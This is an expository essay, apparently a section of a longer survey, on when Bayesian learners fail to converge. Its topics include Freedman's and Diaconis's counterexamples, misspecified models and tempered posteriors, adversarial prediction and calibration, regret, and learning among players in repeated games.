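In this example, the learner sees how many flips it takes to get each tail, instead of single flips. The coin is fair, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One hypothesis is a weighted coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The others are "capped" coins, which behave like a fair coin except that a tail never takes more than m flips, with one hypothesis for every m. With a cap of 20, no event's probability differs from its true value by more than one in a million. But the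 prior weights of the capped coins fall extremely fast as m grows, as e^(−4^m), and the weighted coin has the rest of the prior.

Eventually, a tail takes more than m flips and eliminates the coin with cap m. For a cap of 10, this takes about a thousand observations on average. The data never eliminate the weighted coin, but they count against it by an average factor of 4/3 per observation, or about 10^128 after 1,024 observations. The coin with a cap of 11 started with a weight of about 10^(−1,800,000), so it is still far less probable than the weighted coin. With at most a few early exceptions, each capped coin is eliminated before it can become more probable than the weighted coin. The learner therefore becomes certain that the coin is weighted.

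In Freedman's own example, the prior gave positive probability to the neighbourhood of every distribution over the whole numbers. The data came from a geometric distribution, in which each number is less likely than the last by a fixed factor. Its parameter was 1/4, but the posterior converged on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found that a Bayesian learner can fail at the ordinary problem of estimating a quantity from measurements with random errors. Their learner knows that the errors are symmetric around zero but not how they are distributed. Its prior over error distributions is a version of a standard flexible prior, the Dirichlet process, and gives positive probability to the neighbourhood of every symmetric distribution. The prior is centred on a Cauchy curve, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. When no two measurements coincide,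 the learner in effect judges each candidate value as if the errors followed that curve. Suppose, to simplify, that the true value is 0 and the errors fall very close to 2 or −2, equally often. Values near 1.73 and −1.73 then fit the Cauchy curve better than 0 does. The posterior concentrates near one of these wrong values, and random variation in the errors makes it switch between them for ever.

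In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz published a condition that prevents such failures when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. For every ε above zero, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is less than ε. Over n observations, the data typically reduce the likelihood of these hypotheses, relative to the truth, by a factor of at most about e^(εn). The likelihood of hypotheses further away falls at some faster exponential rate, so if ε is small enough, the nearby ones eventually hold almost all the posterior probability. The condition is in effect a weaker form of dominance, in which the learner's disadvantage may grow, but more slowly than any exponential.

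The capped coins break Schwartz's condition because distributions can be close in probability but far apart in KL divergence. The truth sometimes produces an observation that a given capped coin makes impossible, so each capped coin's divergence from the truth is infinite, while the weighted coin's is only about 0.29. Giving the fair coin any positive weight would also solve the problem, because its odds against the weighted coin would grow by an average factor of 4/3 with every observation. But a prior can give positive weight to only countably many distributions, so a learner that must allow for every possible distribution needs something like Schwartz's condition.

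### Should a learner expect to succeed?

The philosopher Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that Doob's theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians rather than a defence of them. By the theorem, they must give probability zero to their own failure, even when the set of sequences on which they fail is very large. Belot calls this attitude "orgulity", an old word for pride.

Belot measures size by topology instead of probability. Suppose two players take turns extending a string of heads and tails, each adding as many flips as they like. A set of infinite sequences is topologically typical if and only if the second player can always make the resulting sequence belong to it. On their first turn, the second player can add enough heads to bring the share of heads above 99%, then enough tails to bring it below 1%, and they can get closer to 100% and 0% on each later turn. The set of sequences whose share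 of heads swings back and forth for ever, getting ever closer to 0 and 1, is therefore typical. On any of these sequences, the learner with an unknown coin will alternate for ever between being nearly certain that the long-run share lies between 40% and 60% and being nearly certain that it doesn't. Yet the learner's prior gives this set a probability of zero.

Freedman had found something similar in 1965. For most combinations of a true distribution over the whole numbers and a prior, in the same topological sense of "most", the posterior probability of every region of possible distributions comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

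Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that the obligation depends on countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Some Bayesians accept the rule only for finite lists. Elga described a learner who does this and gives probability one to its own failure to reach the truth about a certain hypothesis. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart built on this idea in 2019. They call a learner reasonably modest if it gives positive probability to its failure whenever the set of failures is typical, and they proved that such learners exist.

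Gong and colleagues reply that these learners are not modest in any useful sense. Take a learner that gives 90% of its weight to an ordinary prior and 10% to a peculiar one, which is additive only for finitely many events. The peculiar prior gives every event a probability of either 0 or 1, and it gives 1 to every typical set. Exactly one string of each length then has probability 1, and these strings are the beginnings of a single special sequence, though the entire sequence has probability 0. Let H be the hypothesis that the share of heads swings between 0 and 1 for ever. The ordinary prior gives H probability 0 and the peculiar one gives it 1, so the learner starts with a 10% belief in H. As soon as the data depart from the special sequence, the peculiar prior drops out and the learner becomes certain that H is false, whatever happens next.

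This learner initially gave a 10% probability to ending up certain of a falsehood. Once it becomes certain, that earlier probability does not affect any decision that depends on H. Nielsen and Stewart also describe a learner that gives probability one to every typical set but treats finite strings in the ordinary way. Gong and colleagues object that this second learner is certain of H from the beginning and cannot learn otherwise from any data.

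Their objection to these forms of modesty seems right, since a warning about future beliefs is of little use if the learner ignores it once it has those beliefs. But the objection does not answer Belot's original complaint about ordinary Bayesians. A better answer is that topology is a poor guide to what will happen by chance. Sequences in which the share of heads swings between 0 and 1 for ever are topologically typical because a player who chooses the flips can force them to occur, yet a fair coin has probability zero of producing one. A learner that gives the true chances positive weight is right to give its failure probability zero when chance determines the flips, but that probability is no protection when an opponent chooses them.

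## What happens when the truth is not among the hypotheses?

The guarantees so far require a prior that gives enough weight to the truth or to hypotheses very near it. Practical learners rarely meet this condition. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a statistical model almost never matches exactly how the data arose, and that more data generally does not fix the mismatch. Suppose a learner only observes, and its data come at random from a fixed source outside its hypothesis class.

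### The closest hypothesis wins

The outcome depends on the KL divergence of each hypothesis from the truth. For a truth μ and a hypothesis ν, this average log likelihood ratio is

D(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/ν(x))

where the sum runs over the possible values x of one observation. The divergence is zero if ν gives the true probabilities and positive otherwise.

For two false hypotheses ν₁ and ν₂, each observation x multiplies the odds on ν₁ against ν₂ by ν₁(x)/ν₂(x). The logarithm of this ratio averages D(μ‖ν₂) − D(μ‖ν₁), because the true probabilities μ(x) cancel. If ν₁ has the smaller divergence, the log odds in its favour grow in proportion to the number of observations, and the posterior of ν₂ tends to zero.

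Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. There may be several of these, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theorem to much larger classes of hypotheses, provided the class is not too rich and the prior puts enough weight near the closest hypotheses.

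The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth may not be the one with the most accurate probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 10% of the time, and the learner's hypotheses are 0.1% and 40%. The first is wrong by about 10 percentage points and the second by 30, yet the learner becomes certain of the second. Every head multiplies the odds against the first hypothesis by 400, and heads are common enough to outweigh the tails. Jewson explains that, for the same reason, removing a single outlier from the data can greatly change a Bayesian estimate.

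### A tie that never ends

Suppose that a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 25% of the time and that it lands heads 75% of the time. By symmetry, both have the same divergence from the truth. A head multiplies the odds on the 75% coin by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a tail divides them by 3. Starting from even odds,

odds on the 75% coin = 3^(heads − tails)

The lead of heads over tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability at each flip. Let p be the probability that heads ever get one ahead. The first flip achieves this half the time. Otherwise heads are one behind and have to gain one twice, which has probability p². So p = ½ + ½p², and the only solution is p = 1. Whatever the current lead, heads will therefore eventually gain one more, and by symmetry so will tails. The walk reaches every level and returns to zero infinitely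 often.

A lead of five for heads makes the learner more than 99% sure of the 75% coin, because 3^5 = 243. A lead of five for tails makes it just as sure of the 25% coin. With probability one, the learner becomes more than 99% sure of each of these false hypotheses infinitely often. A fair coin therefore produces the kind of swings that, in the first section, required a specially built sequence of runs that kept doubling in length.

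On average, it takes 25 flips for one side to get five ahead. The learner spends less and less of its time in doubt, because the lead tends to grow with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, the lead is about 80 on average, and a lead of that size gives odds of about 10^38 to 1. At that point, there is about a 96% chance that the learner is at least 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

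The learner's first prediction was perfect, since the average of 25% and 75% is 50%. The evidence then made its predictions worse by moving nearly all the weight to one coin or the other.

An exact tie is a special case, and a small change in the coin breaks it. If the coin lands heads 45% of the time, the divergence is 0.094 for the 25% hypothesis and 0.204 for the 75% hypothesis. Tails outnumber heads by one every ten flips on average, so after 1,000 flips the odds on the 25% hypothesis are typically around 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47 to 1. The learner becomes certain of the 25% hypothesis and stays certain. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives general conditions under which a posterior converges to a single point even though the model is false.

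As in Leike's example in the first section, the false belief harms the learner's bets but not its guesses. A near-tie can look like a tie for a long time. If the coin lands heads 49.9% of the time, the steady drift towards tails takes about 250,000 flips to match the typical size of the random swings. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) shows that a learner's beliefs can oscillate for ever even without a tie if its actions affect what it observes.

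### Worse than the best available hypothesis

If a misspecified learner has finitely many hypotheses and a single one is closest to the truth, its probabilities converge to those of that hypothesis. A learner with infinitely many hypotheses can fail to end up predicting as well as its best one.

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves that a Bayesian learner can be misled for ever when the truth is not among its hypotheses. The learner has to label examples 0 or 1, and it has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules for labelling. In one version of the problem, 40% of the examples are hard, and every classifier gets half of these wrong. One good classifier is always right on the easy examples, so its overall error rate is 20%. The others all make the same mistakes on a little under 10% of the easy examples,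 which brings their error rates to almost 25.9%. However much data the learner sees, its error rate stays at or above that of the bad classifiers, even if the good classifier's prior weight is arbitrarily close to 1.

The learner turns each classifier into a probabilistic hypothesis by assuming that it has the same chance of error on every example. Grünwald and Langford asked three Bayesians how they would handle the problem, and all three chose this method. The assumption is false because the good classifier makes all its errors on hard examples.

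Of the first 100 examples, about 40 are hard. Among the first 2^40 or so bad classifiers, there is probably one that has labelled all 40 correctly by luck. Its observed error rate is less than 6%, against about 20% for the good classifier. With a fixed error rate, the good classifier gives the observed labels a probability of about 2^(−72), and the lucky one gives them about 2^(−32). The prior falls slowly down the list, so the lucky classifier's prior weight is only about 2^40 times smaller, which almost exactly cancels its advantage. If the bad classifiers' error rate is slightly below 25.9%, the posterior favours the lucky one over the good one, by odds that grow exponentially with the amount of data. Any one lucky classifier soon mislabels a new hard example, but further down the infinite list there is always another that has labelled all of them correctly so far.

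If the learner allowed for a different error rate on hard examples, the good classifier would give the labels a probability of about 2^(−40), and the learner would strongly favor it. Grünwald and Langford also show that if the best classifier has an error rate of 1%, the Bayesian learner's average error rate cannot stay above about 8%. A learner that uses only its most probable classifier can do worse than one that averages over all of them. Its error rate can approach 36% when the best classifier's is 20%.

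### The regression experiment

Grünwald and Langford accept that nobody is likely to meet their exact problem in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in linear regression, the standard method of predicting a number y from a weighted sum of inputs. Their learner had 51 models, which used from 0 to 50 inputs. The true y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise.

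A fair coin flip determined how each data point was generated. On one side, y and all the inputs were exactly zero. On the other, the inputs were random and y included noise with a variance of 1/20. The learner's models all assumed that the noise had the same variance at every point. The closest hypothesis had the correct input weights and a noise variance of 1/40, the average for the two kinds of point. The points at zero lie exactly on the line the learner ought to find, so they seem harmless.

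In fact, over 30 runs, they caused the learner's posterior to move to models with far too many inputs. Its predictions of y were much worse than those of the closest hypothesis, and it underestimated how large its errors would be. It recovered only with very large samples, and recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of inputs to 100. When they instead gave every point noise with a variance of 1/40, the same learner did very well with either number of inputs.

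They take this as strong evidence that the learner would never recover even with unlimited inputs, though an experiment with finitely many inputs cannot prove it. They admit that they chose the design to cause trouble. If the easy points vary a little instead of all being zero, the effect is smaller but persists. They report that Rianne de Heide found the same problem in real data on temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, which suggests that it can arise without an artificial design.

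### Good predictions from bad hypotheses

These failures are compatible with a theorem of the statistician Andrew Barron that seems to rule them out. If the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis, the Bayes mixture's average KL divergence from the truth is at most that hypothesis's own divergence plus a term that shrinks to zero. This holds whether or not the learner is misspecified. Both can be true because a mixture of bad hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any one of them, just as the average of the 25% and 75% coins is the fair coin.

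In the regression experiment, the mixture can have noise that varies from point to point, although no single model can. Its predictions are tightly bunched when the inputs are zero and widely spread elsewhere, much like the real data. After about 90 points in one run, the mixture had given the data more than e^30 times the probability that the closest hypothesis had. If the data had come from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the chance of such a large advantage over that hypothesis would have been less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a code based on the mixture would compress the data far more than should be possible. A learner could check for it as a warning sign.

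The learner did well on log loss, which scores the probabilities it gives to what happens, but its best guess for y, an average over badly fitted lines, was poor. Within the class of linear models, a smaller KL divergence means better guesses. This relation no longer holds for a mixture of linear models, which lies outside the class.

Adding every mixture to the hypothesis class solves the problem for the two coins, but Grünwald and Langford give an example in which it makes matters worse. On each input, one of three classifiers, chosen at random, is right, and the other two give the same random answer, so each classifier is wrong a third of the time. An equal mixture of the three has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than any of them alone, because it can predict with certainty whenever all three agree, and they are then always right. But when the other two are both wrong, they outvote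 the one that is right. This happens on half the inputs, so a learner that settled on this mixture would be wrong half the time instead of a third.

### Giving the evidence less weight

Suppose that a faulty recorder writes down every coin flip twice, and the learner takes the entries for separate flips. Its odds then move too fast, since each head counts as two. Taking the square root of every likelihood would correct this exactly. A tempered posterior generalises the idea by raising the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

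tempered posterior of ν ∝ prior weight of ν × (probability of the data under ν)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never learns anything.

The coin that lands heads 45% of the time shows how a smaller power can help. The 25% hypothesis is the closer one, but an early run of heads can still make the learner more than 99% sure of 75%. The chance that this ever happens is about 37%, the probability that heads ever get five ahead. Ville's inequality would allow far less, but it requires the likelihood ratio to have a mean of at most 1, and here the mean is 0.45 × 3 + 0.55/3, or about 1.53. After tempering, the condition becomes

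0.45 × 3^η + 0.55 × 3^(−η) ≤ 1

which holds for every η up to about 0.18. With η = 0.18, heads need a lead of 24 to make the learner 99% sure of 75%, and the chance of that is only about 0.8%. The price is that the learner needs between five and six times as many flips to build up the same odds on the closer hypothesis.

Grünwald and van Ommen use the same condition to explain why tempering works in general. Let ν* be the closest hypothesis, and replace each hypothesis ν with

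μ(x) × (ν(x)/ν*(x))^η

If η is small enough, these values add up to at most 1 for every ν, so they can serve as probabilities. The replacement for ν* is μ itself, so the new class contains the truth. Ordinary Bayesian updating on the new class gives exactly the tempered posterior on the old one. The usual convergence theorems therefore apply, and the tempered posterior concentrates on ν*.

A tempered posterior still concentrates on a false hypothesis. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that tempered and ordinary posteriors, when they converge, concentrate on the same hypotheses. The power can change how fast this happens, or make convergence possible where the ordinary posterior fails to converge. The learner with the 45% coin still becomes certain of the 25% hypothesis. Tempering also doesn't resolve the tie with the fair coin,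 where no power above zero meets the condition. Any fixed power only increases the lead a hypothesis needs for near-certainty, and the random walk still reaches that lead infinitely often.

### Choosing the power

The right power depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate that power from the data. Ordinary Bayesian methods fail to do this in the regression experiment because they favour powers that give the mixture a low log loss, and that loss is lowest just when the individual hypotheses are bad. Grünwald's SafeBayes method instead scores hypotheses individually. For each of a range of powers, it goes through the data in order, computing the tempered posterior from the observations so far. It then calculates the log loss on the next observation of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior, averaged over the possible draws. SafeBayes chooses the power with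 the lowest total loss.

In the regression experiment, SafeBayes soon found the model with four inputs. It needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy as it did when the noise was uniform, which is as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. In a version with polynomial curves and 100 points, it chose a power of about 0.4.

The proofs cover less than the experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen explain in the paper's supplement that the main theorem requires a limit on how much any two hypotheses can differ in the probability they give an observation, and ordinary regression models do not meet this requirement. The theorem also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far rather than the latest one. The chosen power can depend on the order of the data, even when that order is irrelevant. Tempering also cannot make up for a prior with too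 little weight near the best hypothesis, which is why the learner with the capped coins failed.

Statisticians also choose the power to correct overconfidence. In a misspecified model, a range of values to which the learner gives 95% probability may contain the closest value much less than 95% of the time, and only about 83% of the time in the case of the doubled coin flips. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for a power that tends to reduce this overconfidence in simulations. The method in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) adjusts the power as data come in, so that it tends to 1 if the model is right and to a lower value if it is not. But Jewson points out that a model with several unknown quantities may need a different correction for each, which a single power cannot provide.

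One recent proposal for choosing the power was to simulate data from the tempered posterior and pick a power for which the simulations resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with known noise, this check gives the same result for every power, so it cannot be used to choose one.

Tempering also matters less for prediction as data accumulate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) reports a proof that a tempered learner's predictions converge to those of the single best-fitting hypothesis, as long as the power stays bounded. This fits the regression experiment, in which the ordinary learner with 50 inputs eventually recovered. Tempering therefore seems most useful for prediction when the hypotheses are numerous or complex compared with the data available.

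## What can an adversary do to a learner that chance cannot?

An adversary who knows how the learner works can deliberately put the truth outside the learner's hypothesis class. In the last section it lay outside only by chance. Suppose a computer program predicts a sequence of zeros and ones. The adversary runs a copy of the program on the digits so far and shows the digit it didn't predict, so the program is wrong every time. If the program gives probabilities instead of definite predictions, the adversary shows whichever digit has the lower probability, and the program never gives the correct digit more than 50%.

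Logicians call this trick diagonalisation. The adversary's method is a program, so the sequence it produces is computable. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that the adversary needs only the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions, so every simple predictor fails completely on some simple sequence. A predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be about n bits long itself, and Legg shows that little more than n bits is enough.

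In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used diagonalisation to argue against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a general logic of induction. Putnam wanted such a logic to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

The universal mixture M learns every computable sequence, so no computable adversary can keep it wrong for ever. This is possible only because M is not computable, so the adversary has no program to copy. Sterkenburg argues that this is little help to anyone who wants to make predictions. A person using M would have to stop approximating it at some point and use the current value. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and a computable adversary can defeat it by diagonalisation.

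Suppose an adversary with more than a computer's powers always shows the digit that M gives the lower probability. The online discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction* (Ebtekar, 2022) shows that M's probabilities then converge to 50%. By dominance, M's probability for the digits so far never falls below w times the fair coin's, where w is the fair coin's prior weight. M never gives the digit shown more than the coin's one half, so it can't make up for the times it gives less, and it can give much less only a limited number of times. With w = 1/1,024, it could give the digit shown 25% or less at most ten times. M ends up treating the adversary as a fair coin, which is sensible, but if it has to name the likelier digit, it is still wrong every time.

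### Forecasts that match the record

People often judge a forecaster by calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, but as with Doob's theorem, this is the probability according to the Bayesian's own prior.

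Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior can guarantee calibration on every sequence. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) give a simple rule that an adversary can use to defeat any forecaster who does not randomise. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or less and keeps it dry otherwise. It always rains after a forecast of 40% and never after one of 60%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

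Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can solve this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random, which makes it possible to become calibrated on any sequence. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's random choice.

A later method of Foster's shows how this can work. Suppose the forecaster uses only the figures 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and records how often it rained after each. If the record for some figure is within five points of that figure, the forecaster uses it again. If no record is that close, every figure has had either too much rain or too little. The 5% figure can only have had too much, and the 95% figure can only have had too little, so somewhere between them a figure with too much rain must be next to a higher one with too little, say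 35% and 45%. The forecaster picks one of these two at random. Rain after 45% improves the record, and so does a dry day after 35%. To make the record worse reliably, the adversary would have to know which of the two the forecaster had picked.

Gupta and Ramdas found that the forecaster does not need randomness if they announce both figures, as in "35% to 45%", and a rainy day counts towards the higher figure and a dry day towards the lower. With these ten figures, the average calibration error after 1,000 days exceeds the five-point tolerance by at most one point.

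The task is harder without a fixed tolerance. The total error is found by taking, for each probability the forecaster uses, the gap between the number of rainy days and the number the forecasts implied, then adding up these gaps. Foster and Vohra's bound on this total grows as T^(2/3) over T days. Dai and Fishelson (2026) lowered the exponent to about 0.663 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Under both bounds, the average error per day tends to zero.

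But calibration is a weak test of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first predicts which days it will rain.

Stricter tests do not necessarily help. In *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Drucker recounts a theorem of Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict in finite time. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can pass such a test with probability 95%, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can do the same by randomising. However, this strategy may take an impractical amount of computation.

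### A limit that holds on every sequence

An adversary can do much less damage when the learner pays for its probabilities and not for its guesses. Under logarithmic loss, or log loss, a learner that gives probability p to what happens loses ln(1/p). Over a whole string x, the Bayes mixture's total loss is −ln ξ(x). Dominance gives, for every hypothesis ν with prior weight w,

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln(wν(x)) = −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w)

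The learner's total loss therefore never exceeds ν's by more than ln(1/w). This bound involves no true environment and no average over outcomes, so it holds on every sequence, including one that an adversary builds digit by digit. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best hypothesis, or of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

When the two-coin learner faces endless tails, its total regret never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. But its best hypothesis is the fair coin, which loses about 0.69 on every flip, so the learner predicts badly despite its low regret.

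### Why counting errors is different

No such guarantee exists for a learner that has to name a digit and is penalised for each error. In the discussion that Ebtekar started, Tor Lattimore gave the standard example. A learner takes advice from two experts, one that always says 0 and one that always says 1. If the learner does not randomise, an adversary can make it wrong in all T rounds. One of the experts is right in every round, so the better expert makes at most T/2 errors. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, however it weighs the experts.

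Under log loss the learner could hedge by giving each digit a probability of 50%. A learner that must say 0 or 1 can hedge only by choosing at random. Exponential weighting is one way to do this. The learner starts by giving N experts equal weights that add up to 1. In each round, it picks an expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and copies that expert's prediction. After the round, it multiplies each wrong expert's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

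Let p be the share of the weight on experts who are wrong in a given round, which is also the learner's chance of error. The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − p + pe^(−η), and a standard inequality shows that this is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). If the learner makes E errors on average over T rounds, the final weight is therefore at most e^(−ηE + η²T/8). But the best expert, who made L errors, still has a weight of e^(−ηL)/N. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

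E − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

This is about 59 for 10,000 rounds and two experts, and only about 263 for a million experts. These figures hold even if the adversary knows the weights exactly, as long as it has to fix each digit before the learner makes its random choice.

These weights are also a Bayesian posterior. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024, and the weights match those of a Bayesian with two hypotheses, one that the first expert is right 50.6% of the time and the other that the second expert is. Because 50.6% is so close to chance, each error changes the weights only slightly, which has much the same effect as tempering.

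Chance alone can cause most of this regret. If a fair coin chooses the digits, any learner makes 5,000 errors on average in 10,000 rounds. Either heads or tails will finish ahead by about 80 on average, so the better expert makes only about 4,960 errors. The expected regret is therefore about 40, and no adversary can raise it above 59.

Randomness can also help a learner that needs to be right only once. Suppose an engineer needs one safe minute for a repair, and an adversary may choose a single minute to be dangerous. Any fixed rule fails against some adversary, but choosing at random from the next 100 minutes fails at most 1% of the time. Drucker proves that even if the adversary knows the engineer's strategy and can make up to 5% of minutes dangerous in the long run, the engineer can find a safe one with a probability as close to 95% as they like. To do this, they must track how often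 minutes have been dangerous so far and become more willing to act after quiet periods.

Drucker also shows that, for any sequence of zeros and ones, a learner that may choose which upcoming stretch to forecast can predict the share of ones in it to within any margin, with any probability below 1. This is possible because the share of ones can't differ greatly between neighbouring stretches at every scale, since the differences would add up to more than a share between 0 and 1 can vary. The chosen stretch may have to be enormously long.

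### When low regret is not enough

Regret compares the learner with alternatives facing the same observations. If an opponent reacts to the learner, different behaviour would have led to different observations, and regret ignores this.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 0.75 if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 1 and the other nothing. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the learner defects, and then defects for ever. A learner that always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.25 in every later round. Against the moves the opponent actually made, always cooperating would have earned 0.75 once and then nothing, so the learner has no regret. Yet if it had cooperated from the start, it would have earned 0.75 in every round.

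Low regret can also be too little when learners compete. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study investors in a market where one of several states occurs at random in each period, always with the same probabilities. Each asset pays out in one state only. The investors divide their wealth among the assets and want it to grow as fast as possible, which makes their loss a form of log loss. For any two investors A and B,

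A's wealth / B's wealth = starting ratio × e^(B's regret − A's regret)

If A's regret keeps growing relative to B's, however slowly, A's share of the market tends to zero.

A Bayesian learner has bounded expected regret if it considers a finite list of possible probabilities that includes the true ones. A "no-regret" learner's regret may grow without limit, but its average regret per period tends to zero. In a market with two states, a learner that allows for every possible probability typically has a regret of about ½ ln T after T periods. Its wealth relative to the Bayesian's then shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and is on the order of a thousandth after a million periods. Its share of the market's wealth therefore tends to zero, even though computer scientists usually count such low regret as success.

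The result reverses if the Bayesian's list is even slightly wrong. The Bayesian settles on the closest hypothesis and loses a little in every period, so its regret grows in proportion to T and any no-regret learner eventually drives it out. But if the closest hypothesis is off by one percentage point and the competitor's regret grows as √T, the Bayesian can hold more than half the wealth for up to about 25 million periods.

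Easley and colleagues simulated such a contest in a market where one state occurred 70% of the time. The Bayesian's hypotheses put that state's probability at 80%, 90% or 30%, while its no-regret competitor chose between 70%, 90% and 30%. During the first 10,000 periods, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of a million-period run, the competitor almost always held almost all the wealth.

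They also consider a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth but who makes small random errors in weighing new evidence against old. Even if the errors average zero, old evidence gradually fades and the posterior never converges. They conclude that any learner that converges will outlast this one. Very small errors matter little in practice, though. If the errors are 1% and the hypotheses are 70% and 80%, old evidence takes about 14,000 periods to lose half its weight. By then the learner has so much newer evidence that it is almost always nearly certain of the truth, and its losses are tiny.

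The choice between the two kinds of learner therefore depends on how sure one is that the list contains the truth. The two kinds can also overlap. Easley and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities invests exactly as a well-known no-regret method does. Its regret therefore grows only as ln T, even when an adversary picks the states.

### Opponents who also learn

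Opponents often want to win for themselves, and may also be trying to predict the learner. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesians who play the same known game repeatedly. They proved that if each player gives positive prior weight to the strategy the other actually uses, and plays as well as it can given its beliefs, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof relies on merging, which eventually makes each player's predictions accurate, so a player that responds well to its predictions also responds well to its opponent.

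Game theorists call this positive weight a grain of truth, and it is hard to guarantee. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither has considered.

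Working out the best response to a whole class of strategies usually takes more computing power than any strategy in the class uses. John Nachbar proved that if players can learn to predict a wide enough variety of strategies, their own best responses are often not among those strategies. Dean Foster and Peyton Young found games with slightly uncertain payoffs in which fully rational players never learn to predict each other. Whenever one player uses a prediction to gain an advantage, that player changes the behaviour the other is trying to predict.

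Diagonalisation also causes these difficulties, and a reflective oracle avoids it. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the oracle itself. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case, so there is no contradiction.

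*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses such an oracle to define a class of environments. The class includes every computable environment, as well as environments containing Bayesian learners that consider the same class, so each learner can give its opponents positive prior weight. A program can only approximate the oracle, but its successive approximations can converge to it.

A grain of truth is still not enough if the players do not know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose one player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the other always shows heads. Each could easily do better, but each has a prior that makes any change of strategy look disastrous, so neither tries one. Players who use Thompson sampling act for a while as if one hypothesis, drawn at random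 from the posterior, were true, and then draw another. The paper proves that the probability that such players are playing near-best responses to each other tends to 1.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to learners that also predict their own actions. Such a learner can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar learner will choose. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice and so it cooperates, whereas the standard game-theoretic choice is to defect. The paper's convergence theorem still requires a grain of truth, which again comes from reflective oracles.

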